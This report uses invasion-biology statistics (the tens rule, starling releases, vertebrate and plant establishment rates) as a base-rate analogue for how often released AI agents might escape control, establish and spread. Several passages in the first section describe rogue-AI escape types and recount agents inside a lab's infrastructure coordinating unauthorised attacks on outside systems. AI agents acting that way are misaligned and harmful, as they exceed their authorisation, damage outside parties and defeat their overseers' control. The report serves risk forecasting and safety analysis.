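# Invasive species establishment and impact rates as an analogue for misaligned AI

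## What the comparison claims and the terms it needs

An alien species is an organism that people have moved, on purpose or by accident, outside its native range. Biologists have long tracked these movements, and for some groups, especially birds, they know a good deal about which species people released and what happened to them. Most alien species die out, some form lasting populations, and a minority spread far and damage farms, waterways or native wildlife. A few writers on artificial intelligence have compared alien species with AI systems that act on their own, which raises the possibility that biologists' counts could help estimate how often such systems will escape human control.

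Introduced species can have very different effects, as wheat and kudzu show. Farmers took wheat from the Middle East to much of the world, where it became a staple food rather than a source of harm, and it mostly grows where people sow it. Kudzu, an Asian vine, was brought to the southeastern United States as an ornamental plant and now blankets trees and shrubs there. Pearson (2024), in *Biological Invasions*, gives both as examples and adds that most newly arriving species never establish, because conditions are too harsh or native species resist them. How much can we learn about the AI agents that companies now release from how often introduced species turn out like kudzu?

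### The stages of an invasion

Ecologists treat an invasion as a series of stages. In transport, people carry a species out of its native range. Introduction is its arrival in a new region. Establishment means that the introduced population sustains itself without further human help. Spread means that it extends well beyond the place of arrival, and impact means that it changes something people or other species depend on. A widely used scheme published by Blackburn and colleagues in 2011 combines the first four stages with a set of barriers. *Evolutionary dynamics of tree invasions* summarises the scheme this way: a species has to get past geography, captivity or cultivation, survival, reproduction, dispersal and the new environment, and it can fail along the way or boom and then collapse. Kudzu, for example, got past the cultivation barrier, which wheat mostly has not.

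If a species reaches each stage only by way of the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(T, I, E, S, H) = P(T) × P(I | T) × P(E | I) × P(S | E) × P(H | S)

The letters stand for transport, introduction, establishment, spread and serious harm, and the upright bar means "given", so P(S | E) is the share of established species that spread. Researchers usually omit the first two factors and start counting at introduction, because few people record the organisms that die in transit. Suppose that of 1,000 introduced species, 100 establish, 40 of those spread widely, and 10 of those 40 do serious harm. The three remaining factors are 0.1, 0.4 and 0.25, and their product is 0.01, or 1%.

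*Invasion strategies in round goby (Neogobius melanostomus)*, a study of an invasive fish, describes each stage as having "an independent probability of failure". The stage probabilities can be multiplied even if they are not statistically independent, because P(S | E) covers only species that have already established. Fast breeding, for example, may help a species both to establish and to spread. But every fraction must come from the same kind of species in the same kind of region. Multiplying an establishment rate for birds by a spread rate for plants would not give a valid rate for either group. The goby study also notes that biologists have trouble assigning field data to one stage or another, especially between establishment and spread, when a population may stay small for a while before growing rapidly.

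Alien species can also do damage as soon as they arrive, before going through the rest of the sequence, according to *Defining the Impact of Non-Native Species*, which gives the example of a pathogen that immediately sickens local animals or plants. The product counts only harm that follows the full sequence, so it understates the total chance of harm.

### "Invasive" as widespread and "invasive" as harmful

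Invasion biologists disagree about what "invasive" means. Many define it by spread. *Taming the terminological tempest in invasion science* (Soto, Balzani, Carneiro and 82 co-authors, 2024) reserves the word for established populations that have recently spread or are spreading rapidly, and treats impact separately, as relevant to management. *The role of life history traits in mammalian invasion success* likewise applies the word to mammals whose range grows dramatically after they establish.

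By contrast, the World Trade Organization, the Convention on Biological Diversity and the IUCN (the International Union for Conservation of Nature) back a definition under which an alien species is invasive only if it harms the economy, the environment or health, according to *Scientists' warning on invasive alien species* (Pyšek, Hulme and colleagues, 2020). *Are Hong Kong and Taiwan stepping‐stones for invasive species to the mainland* follows the IUCN and includes only species with definitive evidence of negative impact. An alien mammal that has colonised half a continent without documented damage would be invasive in the mammal study but not in the Hong Kong and Taiwan study. Because definitions differ, *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* avoids the word "invasive" in its research questions and refers to establishment and spread separately from impact.

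The choice of definition matters for every percentage in the chain. Of the 100 species that became established in the imaginary 1,000 introductions, 40% are invasive if the word means widespread, and 10% if it means harmful. The correct share of introductions that lead to harm is 1%. A forecaster who mistakes the 10% for a rate of spread, and multiplies it by the chance that a widespread species does harm, counts harm twice and gets 0.25%. Another who mistakes the 40% for a rate of harm gets 4%. The sixteenfold difference between these estimates comes from confusing the two definitions, not from any disagreement about the species.

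Real figures can also leave it unclear whether "invasive" refers to spread or harm. Pyšek and colleagues estimate that about 14,000 plant species have established alien populations and that about 2,500 of these, roughly 18%, are invasive. They take the 2,500 from researchers who compile a global register under the mandate of the Convention on Biological Diversity, which is one of the bodies that define "invasive" by harm. But their abstract describes invasive species as those that both spread widely and affect the environment or human livelihoods. The 18% might therefore be a rate of spread, a rate of harm, or some mixture. The best-known figure in the field, the tens rule, is ambiguous in the same way. It holds that about 10% of introduced species establish and about 10% of those become invasive or pests.

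A count of harmful species also depends on how thoroughly species have been studied. *Defining the Impact of Non-Native Species* notes that no quantitative information on consequences exists for the vast majority of alien species. If the definition of "invasive" requires evidence of damage, unstudied species are grouped with harmless ones. It is safer to use "invasive" for species that have established and spread widely, and to report harm separately.

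### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a set of past cases, called the reference class. Forecasters use it as a first estimate for a new case. For example, Jacob Steinhardt's blog post *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events since 1500 that killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, a rate of about 2% a year. For events that killed 10% of the population, the estimate is about 0.2% a year. Both estimates use the same history and differ only in how many deaths count as a catastrophe.

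Research on forecasting supports starting this way. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023), a collection of base rates for the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. They argued in 1993 that a forecast based on past cases is much more likely to be realistic than an equally skilled forecast based on the details of the case at hand. Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner found that the best forecasters typically begin with a base rate and then adjust it.

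Critics reply that the method ends in "reference-class tennis", in which each side picks the class that suits it and the argument makes no progress. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but doesn't think it defeats the method. Some classes are more plausible than others, the spread of results suggests a reasonable range, and the exercise at least shows which class a person must rely on to reach a high or a low number. This answer is fair, but the range is informative only if the forecaster chose the classes for some reason other than the numbers they yield.

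Invasions are also a difficult reference class for AI because a reference class should contain the new case, and an AI agent is not an alien species. The two can share only a broader class, such as self-maintaining things that people release into systems not previously exposed to them. The invasion record is then a large sample from one part of that class, while AI belongs to another, and how useful the sample is depends on how similar the two parts are.

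### The AI side of the comparison

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. A released AI agent is an AI system that acts in the world with some autonomy after its developer has put it into use. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes such agents as chatbots that "can take their own actions inside digital systems". The two terms overlap only in part, so the choice between them affects the denominator of the rates. Biologists count harmless species as well as pests when they count introductions, so the matching count for AI includes all released agents, not just the misaligned ones. Misalignment is then one reason an agent might get from one stage to the next.

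AI establishment, the hardest term to define, means that agents keep running and replace their losses without an authorised operator. Crawley and Tanaka (2026) supply most of what the definition needs in *Ecology of AI Agents*, which presents what they call a toy theory. They define an AI population as a set of active AI systems, and they count a new member only once it can help to add further members. A copied file of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) therefore doesn't count by itself, and a controlling agent and its subagents count as one unit when they act as one system. Agents drop out when they exhaust their computing budget, lose access, or when someone detects them or shuts them down. Adding one agent does not make a population self-sustaining, because additions must keep level with losses for the population to persist and exceed them for it to grow.

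The definition is based on authorisation because requiring independence from people would be too strict. Any AI agent needs electricity and computers that people built and maintain. House mice and rock pigeons are in a similar position. Pearson describes them as thriving in cities around the world but depending largely on human activity and failing to persist in wilder country, and distinguishes them from species that sustain themselves in native habitats. An AI population that ran on other people's machines would resemble the mice more than kudzu, but it could still be very hard to get rid of.

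| Stage | Alien species | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | People carry it out of its native range | A developer moves an agent from training and testing towards live systems |
| Introduction | It arrives in a new region, by release or escape | The agent starts to act on outside systems, by release or by breaking out |
| Establishment | The population sustains itself without further human help | Agents keep running and replace their losses without an authorised operator |
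| Spread | The population extends far beyond the place of arrival | The agents extend to many organisations' machines |
| Impact | It harms native species, the economy or health | The agents do lasting damage to people, property or institutions |

The upper rows of the AI column already contain cases. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. As of October 2026 the first two had happened and the others remained hypothetical. Sourbut's running example is an attack earlier that year on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Crawley and Tanaka recount that agents inside OpenAI's infrastructure used a message board to share what they had learned about vulnerabilities, and coordinated unauthorised attacks on outside systems. In the table's terms, this was an escape from captivity followed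 directly by an attack, without establishment, much like the pathogen that sickens its new hosts on arrival. A forecast that only multiplied the rates along the chain would have missed it. Since full escape has not happened, there is no observed frequency for AI establishment or anything after it, which is why this report looks to biology.

### Who has drawn the comparison

Most writers who compare AI to invasive species use the comparison as an illustration. Perrigo's *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (2026), published in *Time* after the Hugging Face attack, uses it to explain the risks of an AI escape. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, had earlier used it to support his view that the danger lies in many competing agents rather than a single machine in a laboratory's server room. A table in the appendix to his *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) contrasts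 the older picture of a dangerous AI as an "idiot savant" with a picture of dangerous agents as "selfish or an invasive species".

Essays that collect historical precedents for AI catastrophe cite rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam and rats on oceanic islands, all small introductions that ended in dominance. These cases show that this can happen, but not how often, because the essayists picked them for their outcomes and left out the introductions that failed. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, by contrast, draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to question the premise that AGI would use its power against human welfare.

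Steinhardt's *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* comes closer to measurement, taking its base rates from wars, famines and epidemics. It discusses invasive species when looking for what the causes of past disasters have in common. One group of causes is novel, highly adapted things that copy themselves, and the post includes AI in this group because an AI system can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. This similarity is a reason to think the record of invasions is relevant to AI, but the post gives no invasion rate.

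Other researchers use ecologists' models but not their counts. Crawley and Tanaka adapt an equation for population growth, and say they are not trying to make precise predictions about real AI populations. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems.

Freitas-Groff does use figures on invasive species. One reference class is the emergence of a species far more capable than those around it, and the data for it include the effect of invasive mammals on island bird extinctions, along with the extinctions of large animals soon after humans arrived. The bird figure helps set the priors (starting probabilities) for human extinction. It covers only the end of the chain, because it measures what happens to native birds where mammals have already invaded and leaves out mammals that reached an island and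 died there.

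## Choosing what counts as one introduction

Anyone counting mammal introductions to an island, including the failed ones, has to choose whether to count species, shiploads or individual animals. This choice can change the establishment rate severalfold for the same events. The record of the European starling in North America shows how large the effect can be.

### One species, many releases

The European starling is now one of North America's most abundant birds, but several early attempts to introduce it "ended in complete failure", according to a 1928 bulletin from the U.S. Department of Agriculture. The bulletin lists releases in Cincinnati from the winter of 1872–73, Quebec in 1875, New York's Central Park in 1877 and Portland, Oregon, from 1889. *The Spread of the European Starling in North America (to 1928)* (Cooke, 1928) adds West Chester, Pennsylvania, before 1850, and Mass Audubon's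 *European Starling* adds Worcester, Massachusetts, in 1884. None of these six attempts left a lasting population, although a pair or two still nested in Portland in 1901. Eugene Schieffelin then released 80 birds in New York in 1890 and 80 more in 1891, and by 1928 their descendants had reached the Mississippi.

If the two New York releases count as one effort, one of the seven efforts succeeded (14%). The success rate per species is 100%, because the only species involved became established.

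The per-release figure is also the less certain of the two. Cooke warns that no records show how many early attempts people made. Stanford University's *European Starlings* mentions only two failures before the success, which would make the rate 33%. The bulletin lists three further plantings that aren't known to have founded colonies, and counting them would lower the per-release figure to 10%. But two of the three took place in 1897, when the New York birds were already multiplying, and a later colony could easily have merged with theirs. Even the early failures are somewhat doubtful. Fugate and Miller (2021), in *Shakespeare's Starlings*, found the popular story of Schieffelin's release almost entirely fictional, and Cambridge Day's *Starlings may have no real link to Shakespeare* (2022) reports that they doubt he alone introduced the species. If some earlier birds survived, the true rate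 per release was higher, though the rate per species would still be 100%.

In *A comparison of success rates of introduced passeriform birds*, Moulton and Cropper (2014) traced a larger sample of 50 species of perching birds released between 1850 and 1900 at nine sites in Australia, New Zealand and the United States. Seventeen of the 50 species (34%) established at one site or more. They count one species at one site as a release, and 69 of 170 releases (41%) succeeded. The rate per release is higher here because the 17 successful species were released at almost six sites each on average, and the other 33 at about two. So there is no rule of thumb for converting one rate into the other.

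Their unit also hides some failures. The table records the Central Park flock of 1877 and Schieffelin's birds together as a single success under "starling, New York".

| Unit, for the starling | Established | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Species in North America | 1 of 1 | 100% |
| Species at a site, all nine sites | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| Species at a site, United States only | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Release effort in North America up to 1891 | 1 of 7 | 14% |

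All four rates are correct, but they apply to different questions. Someone deciding whether to release a crate of birds needs a rate like the one in the last row. If enthusiasts keep releasing starlings and a government wants to know whether the species will eventually establish itself, it needs the rate in the first row.

### Colonisation pressure and propagule pressure

Biologists had a version of this problem with the term "propagule pressure". *The more you introduce the more you get* (Lockwood, Cassey and Blackburn, 2009) found at least three definitions in use and gave one of them a separate name, "colonisation pressure", meaning the number of species that people release at a single location. Propagule pressure applies to one species, and Pearson divides it into the number of releases and the number of individuals in each.

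If each species has the same chance of establishing, doubling the number of species introduced doubles the expected number that establish. Releasing twice as many starlings may raise the chance that starlings establish, but it can add at most one species to the total.

Lockwood and colleagues therefore propose colonisation pressure as the null hypothesis, meaning the explanation to rule out before looking for any other. If one island has 20 alien bird species and another has five, the first may simply have received four times as many species. In Moulton and Cropper's data, the New Zealand sites received an average of 24 species each and the American sites about 13, but an average of 12 species became established at each New Zealand site and only one at each American site. Most of the gap therefore comes from a difference in establishment rates, which a count of established species alone could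 not have revealed.

For AI, colonisation pressure corresponds to the number of different models that developers release. Propagule pressure corresponds to the number of copies of one model and how many times people launch them. "Millions of agents" usually refers to propagule pressure.

### The case for counting populations

Haubrock, Soto and colleagues (2024), in *Biological invasions are a population-level rather than a species-level phenomenon*, argue that the right unit is the population, not the species. They define a population as a group that reproduces locally, within a set area, and whose numbers rise and fall independently. They write that "no species is invasive everywhere". Natural selection and local conditions act on populations, so one population of a species may spread while another stagnates.

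Their evidence comes from long-term samples of invertebrates in European rivers and streams. They took the six most frequent alien species, among them the zebra mussel and the New Zealand mud snail, and tested how the numbers in each population changed over time. Of 228 trends, 12 rose significantly, 8 fell significantly and 208 showed no significant change. They also estimated how quickly each species' spread slowed down in each country, using the curve

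v(t) = v₀(1 + t/σ)^(−α)

where v is the speed of spread, v₀ the speed at the start, t the time since then and σ a scaling factor. A larger α means a sharper long-term slowdown. For the bladder snail, α ranged from 0.26 in the United Kingdom to 4.40 in Greece.

They then compared these results with a standard screening questionnaire that scores a species' risk for a whole country. It rated the six species as high risk in every case but one. The mud snail scored 29 both in France, where its numbers were rising, and in Denmark, where they were falling.

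This is good evidence that populations of one species differ, but weaker evidence that the species scores are wrong. Some of the series covered as few as five consecutive years, which is too short to detect a slow trend, and a population that has levelled off may still do damage. In Denmark, the mud snail was found at more sites even as its numbers fell. Haubrock and colleagues also accept that some traits make a species more likely to invade.

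The choice between counting species and counting populations matters most for rates of harm. According to *A nature-positive future with biological invasions*, an invasive species usually has more harmless populations than locally harmful ones. If a species has one harmful population and nine harmless ones, its rate of harm is 100% when counted as one species and 10% when counted as ten populations.

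### Candidate units for AI

Someone forecasting AI risk has at least five units to choose from. A model family is a developer's line of related models, such as Claude or GPT. A model version is one fixed set of weights. A deployment is a version that one customer has set up with particular instructions, tools and permissions. A running instance is a single copy working on a task. An unauthorised copy is one running without permission from the developer or any legitimate customer.

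| AI unit | Nearest biological unit | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model family | Genus (a group of related species) | Easy to list | Too few for a rate; early and late members differ greatly in ability |
| Model version | Species | Developers name, test and release models by version | The same version can be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another |
| Deployment | Release event, or the population it founds | Captures access and supervision, which decide what an agent can do | No public count; one may run a single instance and another a million |
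| Running instance | Individual | It is the thing that acts, and providers can log it | Most are short-lived and never have a chance to escape; splitting a task among subagents inflates the count |
| Unauthorised copy | Escaped animal | Closest to the start of AI establishment | It has already escaped, so the rate leaves out all the agents that did not; hidden copies go uncounted |

Suppose a developer releases five versions, customers set up 10,000 deployments, and these run 100 million instances. Agents from one deployment escape and keep themselves running. The AI establishment rate is 20% per version, 0.01% per deployment and 0.000001% per instance. All three rates describe the same event, so a critic of the developer could quote the highest and its press office the lowest.

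Of the five units, only the unauthorised copy cannot serve as a denominator for the chance of escape, because it does not exist until an escape or a theft has happened. It suits the narrower question of how often a copy that is already loose persists.

### Copies that succeed or fail together

To get from a rate to a total risk, a forecaster also has to know whether the units are independent. If each of n introductions has a chance p of success, and the outcome of one says nothing about the others, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

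P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 100 introductions are independent and each has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the 100 are copies that always succeed or fail together, they amount to a single trial, and the chance stays at 1%. The expected number of successes is one in both cases, but independent introductions will usually produce none, one or two, while the copies have a 99% chance of producing none and a 1% chance of producing 100.

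Real introductions fall somewhere in between, and Moulton and Cropper's table of bird introductions shows roughly where. In 51 cases, people released a species at two or more sites in the same country. If each site had been an independent trial at that country's average success rate, the species would have established at some sites and failed at others in about 27 of the 51 cases. That happened in only two: the rook in New Zealand and the starling in the United States. Some of this agreement may come from birds flying between neighbouring districts, but most of it probably reflects how well the species suited the country. The same species often fared differently in different countries. Skylarks established at all six sites in Australia and New Zealand and failed at all three in the United States.

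AI copies have more in common than birds of one species do. Copies of one version have identical weights, so a flaw in one is present in all, and an input that triggers bad behaviour in one will often trigger it in others. Copies may also share information. The OpenAI agents in Crawley and Tanaka's account shared a message board, so they were not independent trials in any useful sense. Developers can also make all the copies of a version fail at once by correcting or withdrawing it everywhere.

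But the copies don't behave identically. Customers give them different tasks, tools and permissions, and monitor some more closely than others, and a model's output is partly random. This suggests that a shared flaw would cause trouble only in deployments where conditions allow it. Suppose a version has a 10% chance of carrying a serious flaw and, if it does, each deployment has a 10% chance of an escape. The chance for any one deployment is then 1%, as before. For 100 deployments of that version, the chance of at least one escape is 0.1 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰), or almost exactly 10%. That is far below the 63% for independent introductions and ten times the 1% for perfect copies. Adding more deployments barely raises it, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty is about whether the flaw exists.

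### A rule for choosing the unit

Judging by the bird data, a workable rule is to count the smallest unit whose outcomes are roughly independent and whose failures someone can count. For the birds, that unit is a species in one country, since results rarely differed within a country but often differed between countries. The closest match for AI is one model version in one kind of setting, where the tools, permissions and supervision are similar. A version that writes code with access to company servers would be one unit, however many firms run it that way. The same version answering customers' questions with no other access would be a separate unit.

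This rule reduces millions of instances to perhaps a few hundred units, so any rate will be very uncertain. People will also disagree about where one kind of setting ends and the next begins. Successive versions from one developer share data and training methods, so even these units are not fully independent. A firm that wants to know the risk from its own deployment needs a rate per deployment, which it can't get from a rate per species.

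Published estimates can switch units partway through, which is easy to do with the tens rule because its rates are per species. Multiplying its 1% by a million running instances gives 10,000 expected AI invasions, while multiplying it by ten model versions gives 0.1. The same mistake is harder to see in the formula for the probability of at least one success, 1 − (1 − p)^n, when p comes from a count of species and n from a count of copies.

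Another warning sign is a rate that divides the number of incidents by the number of models. One model can cause several incidents, so this "rate" can exceed 100%. Units can also change between stages. The 69 successful releases in Moulton and Cropper's data involve only 17 species, so a forecaster can't apply a rate of spread per established species to them as if they were 69 species. To check an AI estimate, a forecaster can ask whether the predicted number of escapes would rise tenfold if a developer split each agent into ten subagents that did the same work with the same access. If it would, the forecaster is counting processes as if they were species.

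## Estimating how many introductions establish and spread

Pearson remarks that most newly arriving species never establish, and under the tens rule only one introduced species in ten does. Ecologists have since compared that rate with records of actual introductions, and most of the records show higher rates. Among mammals and birds, half or more of the recorded introduced species established. The evidence suggests that the difference arises partly because the rule is wrong and partly because the records leave out failed introductions.

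### Where the rule came from

Wright and Au (2026), in *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*, credit the rule to an analysis of invasions in Britain that the British ecologist Mark Williamson published with K. Brown in 1986. Williamson stated it again in 1993, when he also applied it to genetically modified organisms, and in 1996, including in a paper with the ecologist Alastair Fitter. By 1993 each step had a definition. An introduced species had individuals living wild, an established species had a self-sustaining population, and the last step was to become a pest. "Introduced" is therefore narrower than arrival in a new region. Williamson would not have counted a palm that lives only in a heated greenhouse in Britain as introduced.

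The data behind the rule came from small groups of plant species in Great Britain and Australia, according to *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024). British plants fit 10% fairly well, but there was no theoretical reason to expect the same figure for birds or beetles. Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, a chapter of Jeschke and Heger's *Invasion Biology*, object that the 10% was not based on a model and expressed only a general idea that most alien species fail or do no significant harm.

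Williamson's 10% stood for anything from 5% to 20% at each step, according to Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*. Two steps at 10% give 1%, but two at 5% give 0.25% and two at 20% give 4%, so even a forecaster who accepts the rule is left with a sixteenfold range.

### One in 100 or one in 1,000

Some accounts of the rule give a final rate of one species in 100 and others one in 1,000, because they start counting at different points. Wright and Au give the two-step version, which starts with introduced species. Jeschke and colleagues add an earlier step, in which about 10% of the species that people transport beyond their native range escape into the wild. Under this longer version, if nurseries import 1,000 plant species, 100 grow wild, ten establish and one becomes invasive. The shorter version starts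 counting from the 100 species growing wild.

The two versions agree about a plant that already grows wild. Using one in 1,000 for that plant would make the risk look ten times smaller than the rule implies. A forecaster could make the same mistake with AI by applying one in 1,000 to agents that already act on outside systems, when that figure would have to be a share of everything developers build, including models that never leave the laboratory.

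Few researchers have tested the extra step, escape or release. Of the 74 tests of the rule that Jeschke and colleagues collected, seven concerned this step, 50 concerned establishment, and 17 concerned spread or pest status.

Jeschke and Pyšek split the tens rule into two rules to separate spread from harm. Under their "invasion tens rule", 10% of species complete each step (release, establishment and spread) after completing the one before. Under their "impact tens rule", about 10% of established species, and about 1% of introduced species, do significant harm.

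### Rates for vertebrates

In *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2005) took every freshwater fish, mammal and bird native to either continent and checked which ones people had introduced to the other, which of those had established, and which had then spread. People had introduced only about 5% of the species in each direction. About 50% of the introduced species established, and about 50% of those spread. So about 25% of introduced species both established and spread, compared with 1% under the tens rule.

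Starting from all native species, rather than from a list of known invaders, avoids selecting species for their success. It doesn't solve the problem of missing records, because a species that people released and that died out unnoticed is counted among the 95% that apparently never crossed the ocean. The samples are also fairly small. The two continents have about 2,400 native species in these groups, so the establishment rate is based on roughly 120 species and the spread rate on about 60.

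A high rate at one step doesn't imply a high rate at the next. In *Determinants of vertebrate invasion success in Europe and North America*, Jeschke and Strayer (2006) found that people were much more likely to introduce game species than unhunted ones, but that game species tended to be less likely to establish and spread. Establishment and spread rates therefore depend partly on which animals people chose to introduce.

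Jeschke (2008), in *Across islands and continents, mammals are more successful invaders than birds*, extended the comparison to the whole world. On average across islands and continents, 79% of introduced mammal species established, and 63% of those became invasive. For birds the figures were 50% and 34%. Multiplying the two rates implies that about 50% of introduced mammal species and 17% of introduced bird species became invasive. Jeschke had no worldwide data on propagule pressure and left the cause of the difference open. Mammals may be better invaders, or people may have released them in larger numbers or more often.

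*The invasion ecology of mammals* (Clout and Russell, 2008) counts 124 species of land mammal as successful invaders, or 2.6% of all living land mammal species. This is consistent with the 50% figure, which applies only to animals that people have already released, because people have never introduced most mammal species anywhere.

Introduced amphibians and reptiles also establish more than 10% of the time. *Global assessment of establishment success for amphibian and reptile invaders* (Ferreira, Callahan and colleagues, 2012) reports mean establishment rates of 67% for amphibians and 62% for reptiles. Its raw counts give lower rates of 56% for amphibians (206 successful and 165 failed introduction records) and 47% for reptiles (560 successful and 641 failed). The most likely explanation is that the means give equal weight to places or species with very different numbers of records. For example,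 if one island has one success from one introduction and another has two successes from ten, the mean of the two islands' rates is 60%, although only three of the 11 introductions succeeded.

*Invasion dynamics of super invaders*, a mathematical paper from 2025, cites a global data set in which 744 of 1,466 bird introduction events failed. The other 49% succeeded, almost the same share as Jeschke found for species. The agreement is partly luck, since rates per event and per species can easily differ, as they did in Moulton and Cropper's sample of perching birds.

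### Reviews of the tests

Jeschke and colleagues searched scientific journals for tests of six well-known hypotheses about invasions and found 371, including the 74 on the tens rule. They judged those 74 by Williamson's own margin, counting a rate from 5% to 20% as support for the rule, a rate above 25% as evidence against it, and anything else as undecided. Only 28% of the 74 tests supported the rule. Support was higher for plants and invertebrates than for vertebrates, but it did not exceed 50% in any group or habitat.

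Scoring tests this way treats 26% and 79% as equally bad for the rule. Jeschke and Pyšek instead kept the actual percentages, enlarged the collection to 102 tests from 65 publications, and averaged the results in a random-effects meta-analysis. This method gives more weight to precise studies and assumes that the true rate varies from study to study. They found that, on average, more than 40% of introduced species established and more than 30% of established species spread. They also grouped the tests by kind of organism, pooling release, establishment and spread, and found that 51% of vertebrates got through a typical step, compared with 24% of plants and 23% of invertebrates.

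One proposal would replace the invasion tens rule with a 50% rule for vertebrates and a 25% rule for other organisms. After two steps, one in four vertebrate species would remain, compared with about one in 16 species of other organisms.

The new rules fit the data better than 10% does, but they should be used with care. The vertebrate figure comes from 34 tests, the plant figure from 21, and the invertebrate figure from only eight. With so many vertebrate tests, the overall averages of 40% and 30% are a poor guide to insects. The 25% figure for plants averages over different steps, so the true rate could be well below it at establishment and well above it at spread. Jeschke and Pyšek point out that their rules have no more theory behind them than the old one and, like it, ignore how large a region is and how long species have had to establish there.

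Jeschke and Pyšek found that about one in four established species had a significant harmful effect, as did 16% of introduced species. Among plants, 18% of established species and 6% of introduced species did harm. The overall averages don't fit together well. If a little over 40% of introduced species establish and a quarter of those do harm, then slightly more than 10% of introduced species should do harm, but the direct estimate is 16%. Some species may have done harm without establishing. More probably, the tests of establishment and harm covered different species, so multiplying their averages gives only a rough answer. Jeschke and Pyšek thought the evidence on harm was too thin, and the definitions too varied, to propose a replacement for the impact tens rule.

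The original rule has persisted despite these results. In a survey of more than 350 experts, it was the seventh best known of 33 invasion hypotheses, and Jeschke and Pyšek call it "a sort of zombie idea". Wright and Au present it in 2026 but say it lacks empirical support and give the 25% rule as the proposed alternative. Neither their paper nor *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* tests the rule on new data. The most recent large test seems to be the study of plants by Pfadenhauer and Bradley.

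### Rates for plants

Pfadenhauer and Bradley compiled a database of 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plant species. They found that on average 17% of established alien plants were invasive at the scale of a country and 25% at the scale of a continent. They define invasive species as those with negative impacts, so these percentages are rates of harm and are not comparable with the 34% of established birds that became invasive if that figure measures spread. They are more comparable with the 18% of established plants that did harm in the 2018 review, which is close to the country figure.

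The worldwide share is about 24%, because the 9,501 established species must exclude the 2,924 invasive ones. The two numbers add up to 12,425, and NE CASC's *Revisiting the "Tens Rule"* (2024), a summary from the US climate research centre to which both ecologists belong, puts the total at more than 12,000 species. Dividing 2,924 by 9,501 would overstate the share at 31%.

The rate is higher for a continent than for its countries because different plants do harm in different countries. Suppose the same 20 alien plants have established in each of four countries, and two of them do harm in each, so every country has a rate of 10%. If the same two plants do the harm everywhere, the continent's rate is also 10%. But if each country has a different harmful pair, eight of the 20 plants do harm somewhere, and the continent's rate is 40%. Real plants evidently fall between these two cases.

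Establishment depends on area in a similar way. Jeschke and Pyšek give the example that a species is more likely to find a suitable climate, food or partner species somewhere in the United States than in Liechtenstein. They think ecologists have largely overlooked this limit on the tens rule. A worldwide establishment rate, which counts a species as a success if it establishes anywhere, should be higher still. Similarly, an AI agent is more likely to do damage somewhere on the internet than at a given company.

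Rates also vary widely by place. In environments with at least 2,000 recorded alien plant species, Pfadenhauer and Bradley found rates from 7.2% to 33.8%, with higher values on islands and in the tropics. NE CASC suggests a "twenties rule" worldwide but reports an average of only 11.1% for the northeastern states and Canadian provinces, where the old 10% figure is still a reasonable guide to the share of established plants that do harm.

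### Failures that nobody recorded

Botanists can find a plant that has established, but a failed introduction often leaves no trace. For example, if a sailor releases six finches and a hawk eats them within a week, probably nobody will record it. Leaving out these failures makes the establishment rate look higher than it was.

Suppose an island's records list 40 introduced bird species, of which 20 established, so the establishment rate is 50%. Then a historian finds, in old letters and dealers' accounts, another 160 species that were released there and died out. With these included, the rate is 20 out of 200, or 10%.

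The size of the error depends on the share of failures that someone recorded. If p is the establishment rate in the records and d is that share, and if the records include every success, the true rate q is

q = p / (p + (1 − p)/d)

In the example, people recorded 20 of the 180 failures, so d is 11%, and the formula corrects the recorded rate of 50% to 10%. If they had recorded half the failures and the recorded rate were still 50%, the true rate would be 33%.

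The number of failed introductions is often unknown, which was an issue for the figures on mammals and birds. Rodriguez-Cabal and colleagues responded to Jeschke's paper in 2009, and Jeschke replied in *Diversity and Distributions* under the original title, which repeats that mammals are the more successful invaders. Jeschke and Pyšek later cited both the criticism and the reply for this point. They add that ecologists usually know the failures best for mammals and birds. If so, the bias from unknown failures should be worse for most other groups.

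The formula shows how many failures would have to be missing from the records to change the result. If the records included every failed bird species, they would have to lack almost three quarters of the failed mammal species for the true mammal rate to be 50%, the same as for birds. That is possible, so the mammal rate may not really be higher than the bird rate. For the true rates to be 10%, the records would have to lack 89% of the failed bird species and 97% of the failed mammal species. This is hard to rule out entirely for birds, but it seems unlikely for mammals, because people tend to notice releases of animals such as deer or goats.

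Missing records of failed introductions distort a rate per species less than a rate per release, as the starling example showed. They change the rate per species only if every attempt with a species that never established is missing.

Ferreira and colleagues offer some evidence that the bias is real. They found lower establishment rates for amphibians and reptiles in Europe and North America, where they presumed the data to be good, than in the world as a whole. Better records of failed introductions would produce this pattern, but cooler climates could too. Even in these regions, the rates were above 10%.

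Unrecorded failures probably matter most for insects. A US National Academies report notes that thousands of alien plant-eating insects arrive in the United States every year and that few establish. It puts the establishment rate at about 10% for introduced insect species, compared with about 33% for insects that people choose and release to control pests. But it takes these figures from Williamson and Fitter, so the 10% isn't an independent check on the tens rule. Successes are much easier to count. Wright and Au report that about 17 to 20 new species establish in Hawaii each year, but this doesn't give an establishment rate without the number that arrived and died.

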